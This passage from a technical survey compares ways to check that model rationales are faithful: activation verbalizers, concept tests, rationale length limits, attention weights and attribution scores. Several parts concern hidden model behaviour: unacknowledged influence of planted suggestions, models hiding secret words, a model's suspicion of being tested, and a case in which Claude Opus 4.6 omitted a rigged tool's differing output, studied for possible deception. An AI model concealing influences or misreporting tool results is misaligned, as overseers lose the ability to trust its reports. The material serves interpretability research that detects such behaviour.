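If the edits reduce an original gap of 0.50 to 0.30, the recovery is 40%; if they increase it to 0.60, the recovery is −20%. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the version trained on outputs recovered 47.8%, and the one trained on activations recovered 20.4%. For a small Gemma 4 model, training on activations could make recovery negative, even though it brought the edited activations closer to the target than training on outputs did.

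The edits were imperfect, and the remaining errors may have been in directions that later layers use. Those layers could also still attend to the suggestion itself, which appeared in only one of the prompts. NLA training likewise penalizes errors equally in every direction, so a description with a high reconstruction score could omit the small part of the activation that determined the decision.

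The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. In samples of 500 responses, a keyword search and manual check found that Gemma acknowledged the suggestion in only 4 and DeepSeek in 113. Im and colleagues traced much of the suggestion's influence to the question's tokens and to filler tokens, such as line breaks, indents and punctuation.

They checked this in the unmodified models by copying the activations at those tokens from one run into the other, which recovered 16.2% of the gap for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. In every comparison, the chosen tokens recovered at least 2.3 times as much as the same number of random ones. An investigator who runs an NLA only on meaningful words could therefore miss part of the cause. Im and colleagues present this as an answer to the CHIVE result because the activations revealed an influence that the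 text doesn't mention. But they found the influence by intervening on the model, and they studied only one kind of suggestion.

### Checking the reasons a model gives

Researchers can also start from the model's own explanation and check it against the activations, as Bhan and colleagues do with NeuroFaith. Another language model extracts the concepts the explanation names, and the score is the share of those concepts that pass a test inside the network.

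For questions with a hidden step, NeuroFaith tests whether the step named in the explanation can be read from the model's activations. For example, a model might answer that the director of the film *Persona* came from Sweden, with the explanation that the director was Ingmar Bergman. NeuroFaith then uses Patchscopes to look for "Ingmar Bergman" in the activations from the original question. With Gemma-2-27B, it found the named step for 69% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 51% and 33%.

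Even when the four models tested answered correctly, Patchscopes detected the correct intermediate step in only 48% to 65% of cases. In the other cases, the models may have used a shortcut from the film to the country, or Patchscopes may have missed the step. Its output can also include made-up details, so a detected step may not be real.

For classification, Bhan and colleagues test causes by removing a concept's direction c from the activation by degrees:

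h′ = h − λc, with λ from 0 to 1

They fit a straight line to the model's confidence as λ increases. If the confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the slope is −0.30, which suggests the concept supported the label. The paper's formula counts positive slopes as important, so its sign convention is presumably the reverse. On news articles, 55% to 96% of the concepts named in explanations of correct answers passed this test, depending on the model.

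The same explanation can score differently on different tests. Suppose the refund model's explanation for a refusal is that the request was late. The model's activations encode lateness, so the explanation scores 1 on detection, but removing *late request* leaves the refusal unchanged, so it scores 0 on importance. Neither score falls when an explanation omits a cause, because NeuroFaith checks only the concepts named in the explanation.

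Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve self-explanations by training models on CHIVE's experiments. After a model answered a prompt, they asked it whether a particular edit would have changed its behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 40,000. Both then predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts, even on prompts from a different source.

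The skill also carried over to planted hints. In one test, a user gave an opinion about a moral dispute, and Qwen3-8B had to answer whether its verdict would have changed without that opinion. Before training, it answered yes every time. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. On exam questions with planted hints, the trained model still answered yes in 53% of the cases where the hint had not mattered.

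Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues did find a benefit, perhaps because their models were explaining simpler classification decisions.

A model that predicts its own behavior might be using information about itself that other models lack. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims, first about one of the two models and then about the other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as that model predicted its own, so the researchers found no evidence that either used such information. Belinda Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction when they tested the same two models with planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why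 the results differ.

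## How short can a rationale be and stay faithful?

The descriptions in those tests mentioned many things. A rationale of a sentence or two has to leave out most of them, and the cause of the decision may be among those left out. There is also a limit on how much a short message can convey, whatever it includes.

### Counting bits

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a message of n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Suppose a rationale is a list of 10 active features from a dictionary of 32,768, the size that Huang and colleagues used for their concept decoder. Picking one feature takes 15 bits, because 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The order of the list doesn't matter, so the 10! possible orders count as one:

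log₂(number of possible lists) ≈ 10 × 15 − log₂(10!) ≈ 150 − 21.8 ≈ 128 bits

This is a maximum, because some features are common and many occur together, which makes real lists easier to guess. Recording each feature's strength as one of eight levels would add at most 30 bits.

A sentence carries more information when its words are less predictable. If each word carries 8 bits given the words before it, a 16-word sentence carries as much information as the list of features. At 5 bits per word, the sentence would need about 26 words. "The model refused because the customer asked after the 30-day limit" has 11 words, or 88 bits at 8 bits per word, and many of those bits encode grammar and facts the reader already knows, such as that the model refused.

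Readable text carries much less information per token than it could in principle. *StateBridge* (2026), a paper on communication between language models, calculates that 64 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry at most 1,101 bits, or about 17 per token. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) studied notes that language models keep for later use. The models had to remember 110 to 281 bits, which would fit in 7 to 17 tokens at maximum density, but plain-language notes took about 20 tokens per item. A compact code took about 10.5, and the models read it less reliably.

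An activation of 5,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 80,000 bits. No short text can distinguish all the activations that could occur, so some that differ in important ways must share a description. But most of the 80,000 bits may have nothing to do with a particular decision, and the choice between refusing and approving is a single bit. The calculation therefore limits what a short rationale can convey about the whole activation, but it doesn't show that the reason for a decision has to be long.

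Identifying an activation also takes very little information. Denamganaï cites a test by Chalnev in which the right activation could be identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. That choice takes only about 10 bits, little more than one word at 8 bits per word. Chalnev took the result as a sign that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good.

### The information bottleneck

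Lei and colleagues' selector pays a fixed price for each word it keeps, and it is hard to know in advance what length a given price will produce. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, let the developer set a target length instead. They started from the information bottleneck, a principle from 1999 for compressing a signal while keeping what a task needs:

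cost = I(X, Z) − β I(Z, Y)

X is the text, Z is the rationale, Y is the label and I is mutual information. The loss rises with how much the rationale reveals about the text and falls with how much it reveals about the label. A larger β gives more weight to the label, so training allows a longer rationale if the extra text helps the prediction.

These quantities are hard to compute, so Paranjape and colleagues minimized a related cost. Their selector gives each sentence j a probability θⱼ of being kept:

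cost = average of −log q(label | kept sentences) + β Σⱼ KL(θⱼ ‖ π)

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a KL divergence, like the penalty on an NLA's language, and it is zero when θⱼ equals π. The parameter π sets the rationale's length as a target share of sentences, such as 0.2. β now multiplies the compression term, so its effect is reversed. A larger β pushes θⱼ closer to π and gives the label less weight.

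With π = 0.2, the penalty is zero for a sentence with a probability of 0.2, 0.09 for one with a probability of 0.05, and 1.15 for one with a probability of 0.9. The model therefore assigns a high probability to a sentence only if it improves the prediction considerably. After training, the model ranks the sentences by probability and keeps the top fraction π.

The length control worked well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, a target of 20% gave rationales averaging 22% of the sentences, while an older penalty with the same target gave 4%. The classifier was still less accurate with the selected sentences than with the full text, scoring 84.0 compared with 91.0 on movie reviews. On a fact-checking task, raising the target, π, made the classifier more accurate but reduced the overlap with the sentences people had marked.

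Limiting a rationale's length does not stop the selector from encoding the answer for the classifier in its choice of sentences. There are 45 ways to keep 2 sentences out of 10, so the choice alone can carry about 5.5 bits, and a positive or negative label needs only one bit.

### A different length for each text

Making every rationale the same percentage of its text works badly for some texts. In the review "It's just incredibly dull", 20% leaves room for one word, and a standard method picked "incredibly". In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) developed a method that chooses the length for each text. When allowed up to 40% of the review, it picked "incredibly dull".

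The method explains an existing classifier. It takes a ranking of the words by attribution score and masks the top word, then the top two words, and so on up to a limit. The rationale is whichever of these sets changes the classifier's output most when masked. Testing every length is slow, so Chrysostomou and Aletras increased the masked share in steps of 2% of the text, which made the search about seven times faster on long documents.

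Masking more words doesn't always have a larger effect. Suppose masking "45 days ago" in the kettle message lowers the confidence in refusing from 0.90 to 0.50. Masking "cracked" as well removes a reason to approve, so the confidence rises to 0.60. The method would keep the shorter rationale.

On three datasets with a limit of 20% of the text, the average rationale shrank to 15% or 16%. On a fourth, with a limit of 10%, it shrank to 7%. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared these rationales with full-length ones across 48 combinations of dataset, attribution method and rationale type. Comprehensiveness improved in 25 combinations, by up to 50%, and got worse in 10. Sufficiency got worse in 42, as one would expect when the classifier is given fewer words, though usually by no more than 20%.

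The gain in comprehensiveness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method picks the length that changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing. Length also mattered less than the choice of attribution method. On a reading comprehension task, comprehensiveness rose from 0.47 to 0.54 when the method chose only the length for each text, to 0.60 when it chose only the attribution method, and to 0.69 when it chose both as well as whether the words had to be adjacent.

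### Shortening a description

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) included free-text explanations as examples in prompts and found no clear relationship between their length and how much they helped. That experiment tested usefulness, while shortening NLA descriptions gives some evidence about what their words contribute to reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that cutting an NLA's description from about 500 tokens to two or three sentences lowers the FVE substantially, while paraphrasing it barely changes the FVE. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, because the reconstructor was trained on long descriptions.

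An NLA can learn to write less with little loss. For the LessWrong post *NLA explanations can be shortened*, the author trained several NLAs for Qwen3-8B with a penalty on length:

reward = reconstruction reward − λ × number of tokens

With λ = 0.002, leaving out a 10-token phrase reduces the length penalty by 0.02, so it increases the total reward if the reconstruction reward falls by less than that. This setting made descriptions about 40% shorter and lowered the FVE by only 0.015. With λ = 0.001, they were 28% shorter and the FVE was 0.007 higher, which is practically no change. Much larger penalties lowered the FVE below its level before reinforcement learning. At λ = 0.03, the descriptions usually just repeated the last few words of the input, and some were empty.

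### Was the lost material true?

Some of the removed text is probably redundant, since the mild penalties did so little harm. But the post's author couldn't tell how much of the reduction in length came from terser wording and how much from leaving out claims. Only leaving out claims would remove information from a rationale.

Some of the lost material is probably true, because true claims tend to help reconstruction more than false ones do. But Dingeto found reconstructions that depended on false words.

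The newsletter iter.ca describes a possible case in Claude, whose vocabulary includes a special token that capitalizes whatever comes next. At one such token, the description wrongly said that the text would continue with "Capitalizing on". The newsletter suggests that this phrase may have helped the reconstructor represent the capitalization token. If so, deleting the false prediction might make the description more accurate but the reconstruction worse.

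The same author, in *Some observations about NLA explanations*, deleted paragraphs from three-paragraph descriptions of Gemma-3-12B's activations. Removing the first two paragraphs harmed reconstruction only a little, while removing the last one harmed it much more. The last paragraph mostly describes the current token, which an investigator can already read in the text. The short description that is most efficient for reconstruction may therefore be one of the least useful as a rationale. *NLA thought anchors* found a different pattern on math word problems, where the first sentence mattered most.

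None of these tests checked whether the shortened rationale still stated the cause of the decision. That would require decisions with known causes and a comparison of the rationale's claims before and after shortening. According to the post on shortening, a model's suspicion that it is being tested might account for a tiny part of an activation, yet be what an investigator most wants to know. A length penalty would remove any mention of it early if that mention did little to improve the reconstruction.

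A commenter on the post suggested training a series of NLAs with increasingly weak penalties, each starting from the one before. The descriptions might then begin with whatever matters most for reconstruction and add finer detail, so a reader could stop at any point. The details would still be ordered by how much they help reconstruction rather than how much they affect the decision.

### Averaging many positions

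A transcript of 10,000 tokens has 10,000 activations at each layer. Bazzani and Mossing limited descriptions to 150 tokens, but describing every activation could still take 1.5 million tokens. Describing the average of each block of 64 activations would take at most about 23,500. They rescale each activation to length 1 and average over a window of w positions:

average(t) = (1/w) Σ h(t − i) / ‖h(t − i)‖, for i from 0 to w − 1

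Whether a signal can still be found in a wider window depends on how many positions contain it. Secret words, which show up mostly at the start of a reply, became steadily harder to find as the window widened. Invented information became easier to find until the window was longer than the invented passage.

A simple model explains both patterns. Suppose a signal has strength 1 wherever it appears, and each activation also contains unrelated content of strength 1 that points in a different, random direction at each position. Averaging w positions shrinks the unrelated content to about 1/√w. A signal at only one position shrinks faster, to 1/w. A signal at 16 positions stays at full strength until the window exceeds 16, and then shrinks to 16/w. The table gives the strength of the signal relative to the unrelated content:

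| Positions averaged | Signal at 1 position | Signal at 16 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 1 |

Real signals can appear at more than one position. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 models that hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and the descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions. A word that appears this often would fade more slowly than one confined to a single position, but most positions lack the word and would still dilute it.

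Ordinary NLAs train on single activations, so averages are also outside their training data. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained a multiscale NLA, using single positions for 75% of the examples and windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 positions for the rest. With wide windows, it was better than an otherwise similar NLA at revealing secret words and concepts the researchers had added. With single positions, it did about as well on most tests and better on secret words, though the researchers don't know why. The training helps the verbalizer detect weak signals, but it can't recover information that averaging has removed.

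### Leaving out a cause and being vague

A short rationale can fail by omitting a cause or by being too vague to identify one. Suppose the refund model refuses only when a request is both late and casually written. "The request was late" leaves out the casual style. "There was a problem with the timing or style" covers both causes but fits far too many messages.

To measure what a rationale omits, an investigator first has to find the causes of the behavior, usually by editing the message or the activations. The score is the share of those causes that the rationale covers. Researchers who prune an attribution graph can similarly measure how much of the behavior the remaining nodes explain.

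Vagueness can be measured by how many alternatives a rationale rules out:

information = log₂(all candidates / candidates that fit the rationale)

With invented counts for 1,000 refund requests, the two measures come apart:

| Rationale | Causes covered | Requests that fit | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The request was late" | 1 of 2 | 100 | 3.3 bits |
| "There was a problem with the timing or style" | 2 of 2 | 800 | 0.3 bits |
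| "The request was late and casually written" | 2 of 2 | 40 | 4.6 bits |

The candidates should resemble the real case, since even a vague description can distinguish a refund request from a recipe. The description must also fit the real case, or a specific but false description would score well. Bazzani and Mossing's vagueness ratings from a language model are easier to obtain but have no clear unit. Vague descriptions can be long. For a text listing the genres "indie, folk, psychedelic", one NLA produced several lines about "musical qualities" and "alternative music style considerations".

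An investigator can also distinguish a missing cause from vagueness by asking an observer to predict the results of edited inputs and recording the observer's confidence as well as the answers. A missing cause tends to produce confident errors, while vagueness tends to produce uncertainty. For example, an observer given only "The request was late" would confidently but wrongly predict that a formal version of the message would still fail, whereas one given the vague rationale could only guess.

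## How do activation-based rationales compare with attention and attribution?

A simpler way to get a short rationale is to score every word of the input and keep the words with the highest scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras scored words this way before choosing a length for the rationale. The scores can be attention weights, which the model computes anyway, or attribution scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to the output. Neither kind of score requires a trained reader, and the rationale can't include a detail that isn't in the text.

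### Attention weights

In an attention layer, a position compares its query vector q with a key vector kₜ from each position t. The results become weights, which the layer uses to average the positions' value vectors vₜ:

αₜ = softmax(q · kₜ / √d)

output = Σ αₜ vₜ

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they resemble shares of responsibility, but they may not measure it. If the refund model puts a weight of 0.7 on "45 days ago", that phrase can look like the reason for the refusal even if it isn't.

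In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They used BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, with a single attention layer just before the output. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing those weights should change the prediction.

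Attention weights agreed weakly with other measures of word importance. On movie reviews, their rank correlation with gradient-based scores averaged 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Their correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65.

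In the paper's best-known example, from the second test, a model gave a review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with its attention concentrated on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that concentrated on "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Different attention weights can give the same prediction because a BiLSTM's vector for "was" also contains information about nearby words, including "waste". Suppose the vectors for "waste", "was" and "movie" contribute −5, −5 and 0 to the score before weighting. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of −4.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.01. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give the same score.

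Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the second argument. The model learns to compute its attention weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace replaced them with weights chosen separately for each review. The model's own weights can still provide one possible explanation, even though other weights would also have worked.

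Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether learned attention weights improved the models' performance. When they gave every word equal weight, the F1 for classifying news articles barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, so they couldn't use that dataset to settle whether attention explains a model's predictions. The F1 for detecting diabetes in hospital records fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that looked at each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. They also trained a complete model to make similar predictions with different attention, and the simpler network scored only 0.503 with that model's weights. On a second medical task, those alternative weights worked as well as the originals. Attention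 weights therefore often identify words that are useful for the task, but they don't necessarily show why the model made a particular decision.

### Where information goes and whether the model uses it

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes part of the ambiguity by subtracting the component of the weights that has no effect on the layer's output. In the example above, only the combined weight on "waste" and "was" matters, so both sets of weights reduce to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The explanation is then unique for that layer, but later layers may not use the information it adds.

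A transformer has many attention layers, each with several heads that compute separate weights. By the middle of the network, the vector at one word contains information from many others. A head that attends to the period after "45 days ago" may be retrieving the date, but a heatmap of its weights would highlight only the period.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a case in which attention was nearly the same whether a model followed an instruction or not. The researchers told the model not to say a certain word, then compared runs where it complied with runs where it said the word anyway. In the cases where the model was most inclined to say the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.2% of the attention when the model complied and 1.1% when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both. These are averages over heads, so they could hide a single head that behaved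 differently.

An attention heatmap could look meaningful even if the model hardly needs the layer it comes from. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing 8 of the 32 attention layers from a Mistral model lowered its average accuracy only from 0.703 to 0.697, though individual answers may have changed more than the average did.

Attention is informative in other settings. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) used importance maps from one translation model to guide another, and attention-based maps tended to help more than the alternatives. The second model received maps computed from the correct translation, so the test measures how much information the maps contain about that translation, not whether they identify what caused the first model's output.

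The dispute has therefore narrowed. Attention weights accurately describe how a layer combines information from different positions, and the words they highlight are often ones that matter to the decision. But showing that a highlighted word caused the decision still requires an intervention.

### Training attention to look right

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT to attend to the words that people had marked as evidence. They supervised one attention head at the token whose vector BERT uses to choose the label:

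cost = classification error + 10 × average of (attention weight − human mark)²

The human mark is 1 for words in the rationale and 0 for the rest. The second term applies only to posts that people labeled offensive or hateful and that came with a rationale.

Overlap with the human rationales (IoU F1) rose from 0.130 for ordinary BERT attention to 0.539, while classification accuracy stayed about the same. Faithfulness results were mixed. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417, meaning that deleting the highlighted words affected the model slightly less than before.

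The large gain from training was in plausibility. Training worked about equally well for any head in layers 6 to 11, which makes the method easy to apply but also suggests that many heads can learn to reproduce a human rationale whether or not the model's decision depends on them.

### Gradients, paths and Shapley values

Attribution methods start from the output. *Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library for explaining transformers, divides attribution methods into those that change the input and those that use derivatives, and notes that a derivative is the limit of a very small change.

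The simplest score multiplies each input by its derivative:

gradient × input: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight path from a reference input x′, the baseline, to the real input x:

integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + s(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ds

Shapley values, which the Wells Fargo researchers used for loans, average the effect of adding a feature to every possible set S of the others:

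Shapley value: φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present.

Suppose the refund model's refusal score is 6c²l, where c measures how casual the writing is and l how late the request is. The kettle message has c = l = 1, so its score is 6. The baseline is a formal, timely request with c = l = 0 and a score of 0. The methods divide the credit differently:

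| Method | Casual writing | Lateness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Removing one factor at a time | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The derivatives are 12cl for casual writing and 6c² for lateness, so gradient × input gives 12 and 6. Along the path, where c = l = s, the derivatives are 12s² and 6s², which average 4 and 2. The Shapley values are both 3, because neither factor adds anything alone, whichever comes second adds 6, and each comes second in half of the possible orders.

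Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, which means their attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the message and its output on the baseline. But a one-factor rationale would be casual writing under integrated gradients, whereas Shapley values give a tie for the top factor.

A plain gradient can also miss a cause completely. If the score rises until a request is 31 days late and then stays flat, its derivative at 45 days is zero, so gradient × input gives lateness no credit. Integrated gradients does give it credit, because it includes the part of the path where the score was rising.

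For text, each token is a vector, so software usually combines the scores for the vector's numbers into one score per token. The baseline is often a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass through the network, and integrated gradients repeats this at perhaps 16 points. Computing exact Shapley values for a 20-word message requires testing about a million combinations of words, so Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample of altered messages. A related method, LIME, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered messages and uses the weights as scores.

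Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, which researchers should report along with the scores. To score the phrase "45 days ago", for example, a researcher has to decide what counts as removing it. The software could blank it out, replace it with a phrase from another message, or average over phrases that fit the rest of the text, and each choice can give a different score. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

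### An impossibility result

In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some of these problems have no general solution. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear means that if one model's output is the sum of two others', its attributions are the sums of theirs. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting, for example, whether a small increase in a feature will raise or lower the output.

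Suppose two models each compute a refusal score from one feature, lateness (x), which has a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. The first model's score is x, and the second's is 3x − 2x². Both scores go from 0 at the baseline to 1 now, so any complete method gives lateness an attribution of 1 in both models. But reducing x to 0.9 lowers the first model's score to 0.9 and raises the second's to 1.08. A customer therefore can't tell from the attribution whether being slightly less late would help.

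The theorem shows that completeness doesn't guarantee a useful answer. It is about what can happen across all the models in a class, so attribution scores may still be useful for a typical one. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model on inputs chosen to answer it, as CHIVE does with edited prompts.

### Favorite words and positions

Some methods also favor certain words or positions for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two BERT-type classifiers on sequences with random labels. In one dataset, each sequence was 20 periods and commas in random order. The classifiers had nothing to learn and performed at chance on new sequences.

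They then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. An unbiased method would put the top token at each of the 20 positions about equally often, and they measured each method's distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain gradients scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for the newer ModernBERT, and strongly favored the start of the sequence in the ModernBERT example shown. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16, but favored periods over commas in the same example.

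Some of this bias may come from the classifiers themselves, since a network can be more sensitive to its first token even when that doesn't help it classify. But the methods gave different results for the same classifiers, so at least part of the bias must come from the methods. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias.

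Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method because no token had much effect on the prediction, so they didn't reveal the problem. These tests can therefore miss a misleading explanation when a model has learned nothing.

The researchers also tested models that had learned a real task, detecting causal statements, with an F1 above 0.98. Each positive text contained three causal sentences, and the texts covered every possible order, so an unbiased method should have picked each position equally often. For BERT, the methods picked the last sentence slightly more often.

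### Attribution against asking the model

In 2024, attribution looked more faithful than asking a model which words mattered. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, masked the words that each method selected and counted how often the predicted label changed. They allowed every method as many words as people had marked in the same text. The table shows the share of labels that changed for Llama-3-8B after training on each task:

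| Words masked | Comparing two sentences | Checking claims | Medical biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 28% | 9% | 1% |
| Words the model named when asked | 22% | 11% | 16% |
| Highest attention weights | 30% | 11% | 11% |
| Highest gradient × input | 46% | 14% | 19% |
| Words people marked | 51% | 18% | 22% |
| All words | 81% | 30% | 73% |

Gradient × input beat prompting for all three open models on all three tasks. Attention was less consistent and sometimes did no better than prompting. The differences on the medical biographies are small. That test set has only about 110 texts, so a gap of 3 percentage points is about three texts.

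The design put prompting at a disadvantage because the models sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left fewer words to mask. This may be why prompting did worse than random selection on the sentence comparisons. Current models follow such instructions much better, so the result may not hold for them.

The training also mattered. Before training, Llama-3-8B already classified the medical biographies well, and prompting did better than gradient × input, changing 37% of the labels compared with 29%. On the sentence comparisons, two of the untrained models gave nearly the same label to everything, and masking every word changed none of their predictions, so no explanation could have scored well. This helps explain why Brandl and Eberle, who didn't train their models on the task, found little difference between self-selected words and an attribution method.

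Masking the words that people marked changed more of the trained Llama-3-8B's labels than masking the words chosen by any automatic method. In this case, the most plausible rationales were also the most faithful by this measure, though masking an important word also makes the text less natural.

### Comparing methods at equal length

A fair comparison has to control how many words each method keeps. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a popular test failed to do this. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more text and so looks better. On movie reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and got 0.132 for sufficiency (higher is better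 here), while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089.

Huang and Chan make every method keep the same expected share of the text. They raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the average equals a target. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.29. Their square roots are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.45 and keep the same ranking.

With this correction, random scores came last for sufficiency, but no method clearly won. Averaged over five datasets, the results for the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were:

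| Scores | Sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.37 and 0.43 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.46 and 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.46 and 0.50 |
| Gradient × input | 0.47 and 0.50 |

Results were worse on the test that removes high-scoring words. Only two of the eight methods beat random scores on average for both models. One was DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal values with those for a reference input. The other was Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.

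Most methods beat random scores only when they kept more than about half of the words. "45 days ago" is one-eighth of the 24-word kettle message, so these tests provide little support for rationales that short. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context.

The model labeled one review negative, and the decisive phrase was "very little positive". Several methods highlighted "positive" or words near it, which would suggest a positive label. Huang and Chan's method selected the whole phrase.

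A method that works on one version of a model may also fail on another. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on eight datasets. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency often got worse even when accuracy stayed about the same. A company that compresses its refund model would therefore need to test the model's explanations again.

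### No shared test yet

No published study seems to have tested attention weights, attribution scores and activation-based text on the same decisions. The outputs are hard to compare because a tester can delete the five highest-scoring words, but has no single way to delete "a late refund request in casual language". A tester could instead use either kind of output to predict the effects of edits, as CHIVE does for oracles, NLAs and SAEs. Gradient scores would be easy to add to CHIVE. Shapley scores would be harder, because computing them requires running the model on altered inputs, which CHIVE's rules forbid.

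The closest comparison covers only methods that read activations. Denamganaï gave a judge model the output of an NLA, an activation oracle or the logit lens and asked it to pick the true account of a conversation from similar false ones. The score is the judge's improvement over its result with evidence from the wrong conversation, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If the judge's result were 0.40 with the wrong evidence and 0.55 with the right evidence, the score would be 0.15/0.60 = 25%.

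The gain with the NLA's descriptions was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It was 19% with the oracle's answers, at most 7% with the logit lens, and 92% to 100% with the transcript. The oracle received one general request without the list of accounts, so a more specific question might have increased its gain.

Denamganaï also ran the model with and without a hint in the prompt to establish whether the hint had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect this from the activation. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and none of the three readers helped the judge much once Denamganaï removed a shortcut based on knowing the right answers. Here, at least, the activation contained some information related to the cause that the readers failed to put into words, so missing information is less likely to explain every failure on questions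 about causes.

### The misreported tool result

The rigged calculator case shows how the approaches can work together. Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned 492. Its prompt included an instruction to report results accurately and a statement that the user couldn't see the tool's output, so it looked as though the model might be deliberately hiding the discrepancy.

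The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer stored before the tool call. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception and to an incorrect result only at the token where the model gave its answer, so they concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive the user.

In an attribution graph, features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool call, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. When the model produced its answer, it attended to both, but more strongly to the earlier result.

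Scores for input words would have been much less informative here. The stored answer was not a word in the input, so the scores could at best have identified the numbers in the problem. An attention heatmap might have highlighted 492, which the model did attend to, suggesting that the tool's result had determined the answer.

The graph is a form of attribution, but it scores internal features instead of words. The NLA suggested which features to look for, and the graph provided evidence about their effect. This evidence supports the claim that the model relied on its own calculation, but it doesn't test the descriptions' claims about deception. A more direct test of the calculation would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features and see whether the model reports 492.

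### The methods side by side

A rationale can be a claim about the input, the activation or the cause of the decision. The table shows which of these claims each family of methods supports, along with the family's usual test, main weakness and resource requirements.

| Family | Output | Claim it supports | Usual test | Main failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | A weight for each position | None of the three alone; it shows where a layer takes information from | Comparison with gradients or deletion | The model may not use the information | Almost none |
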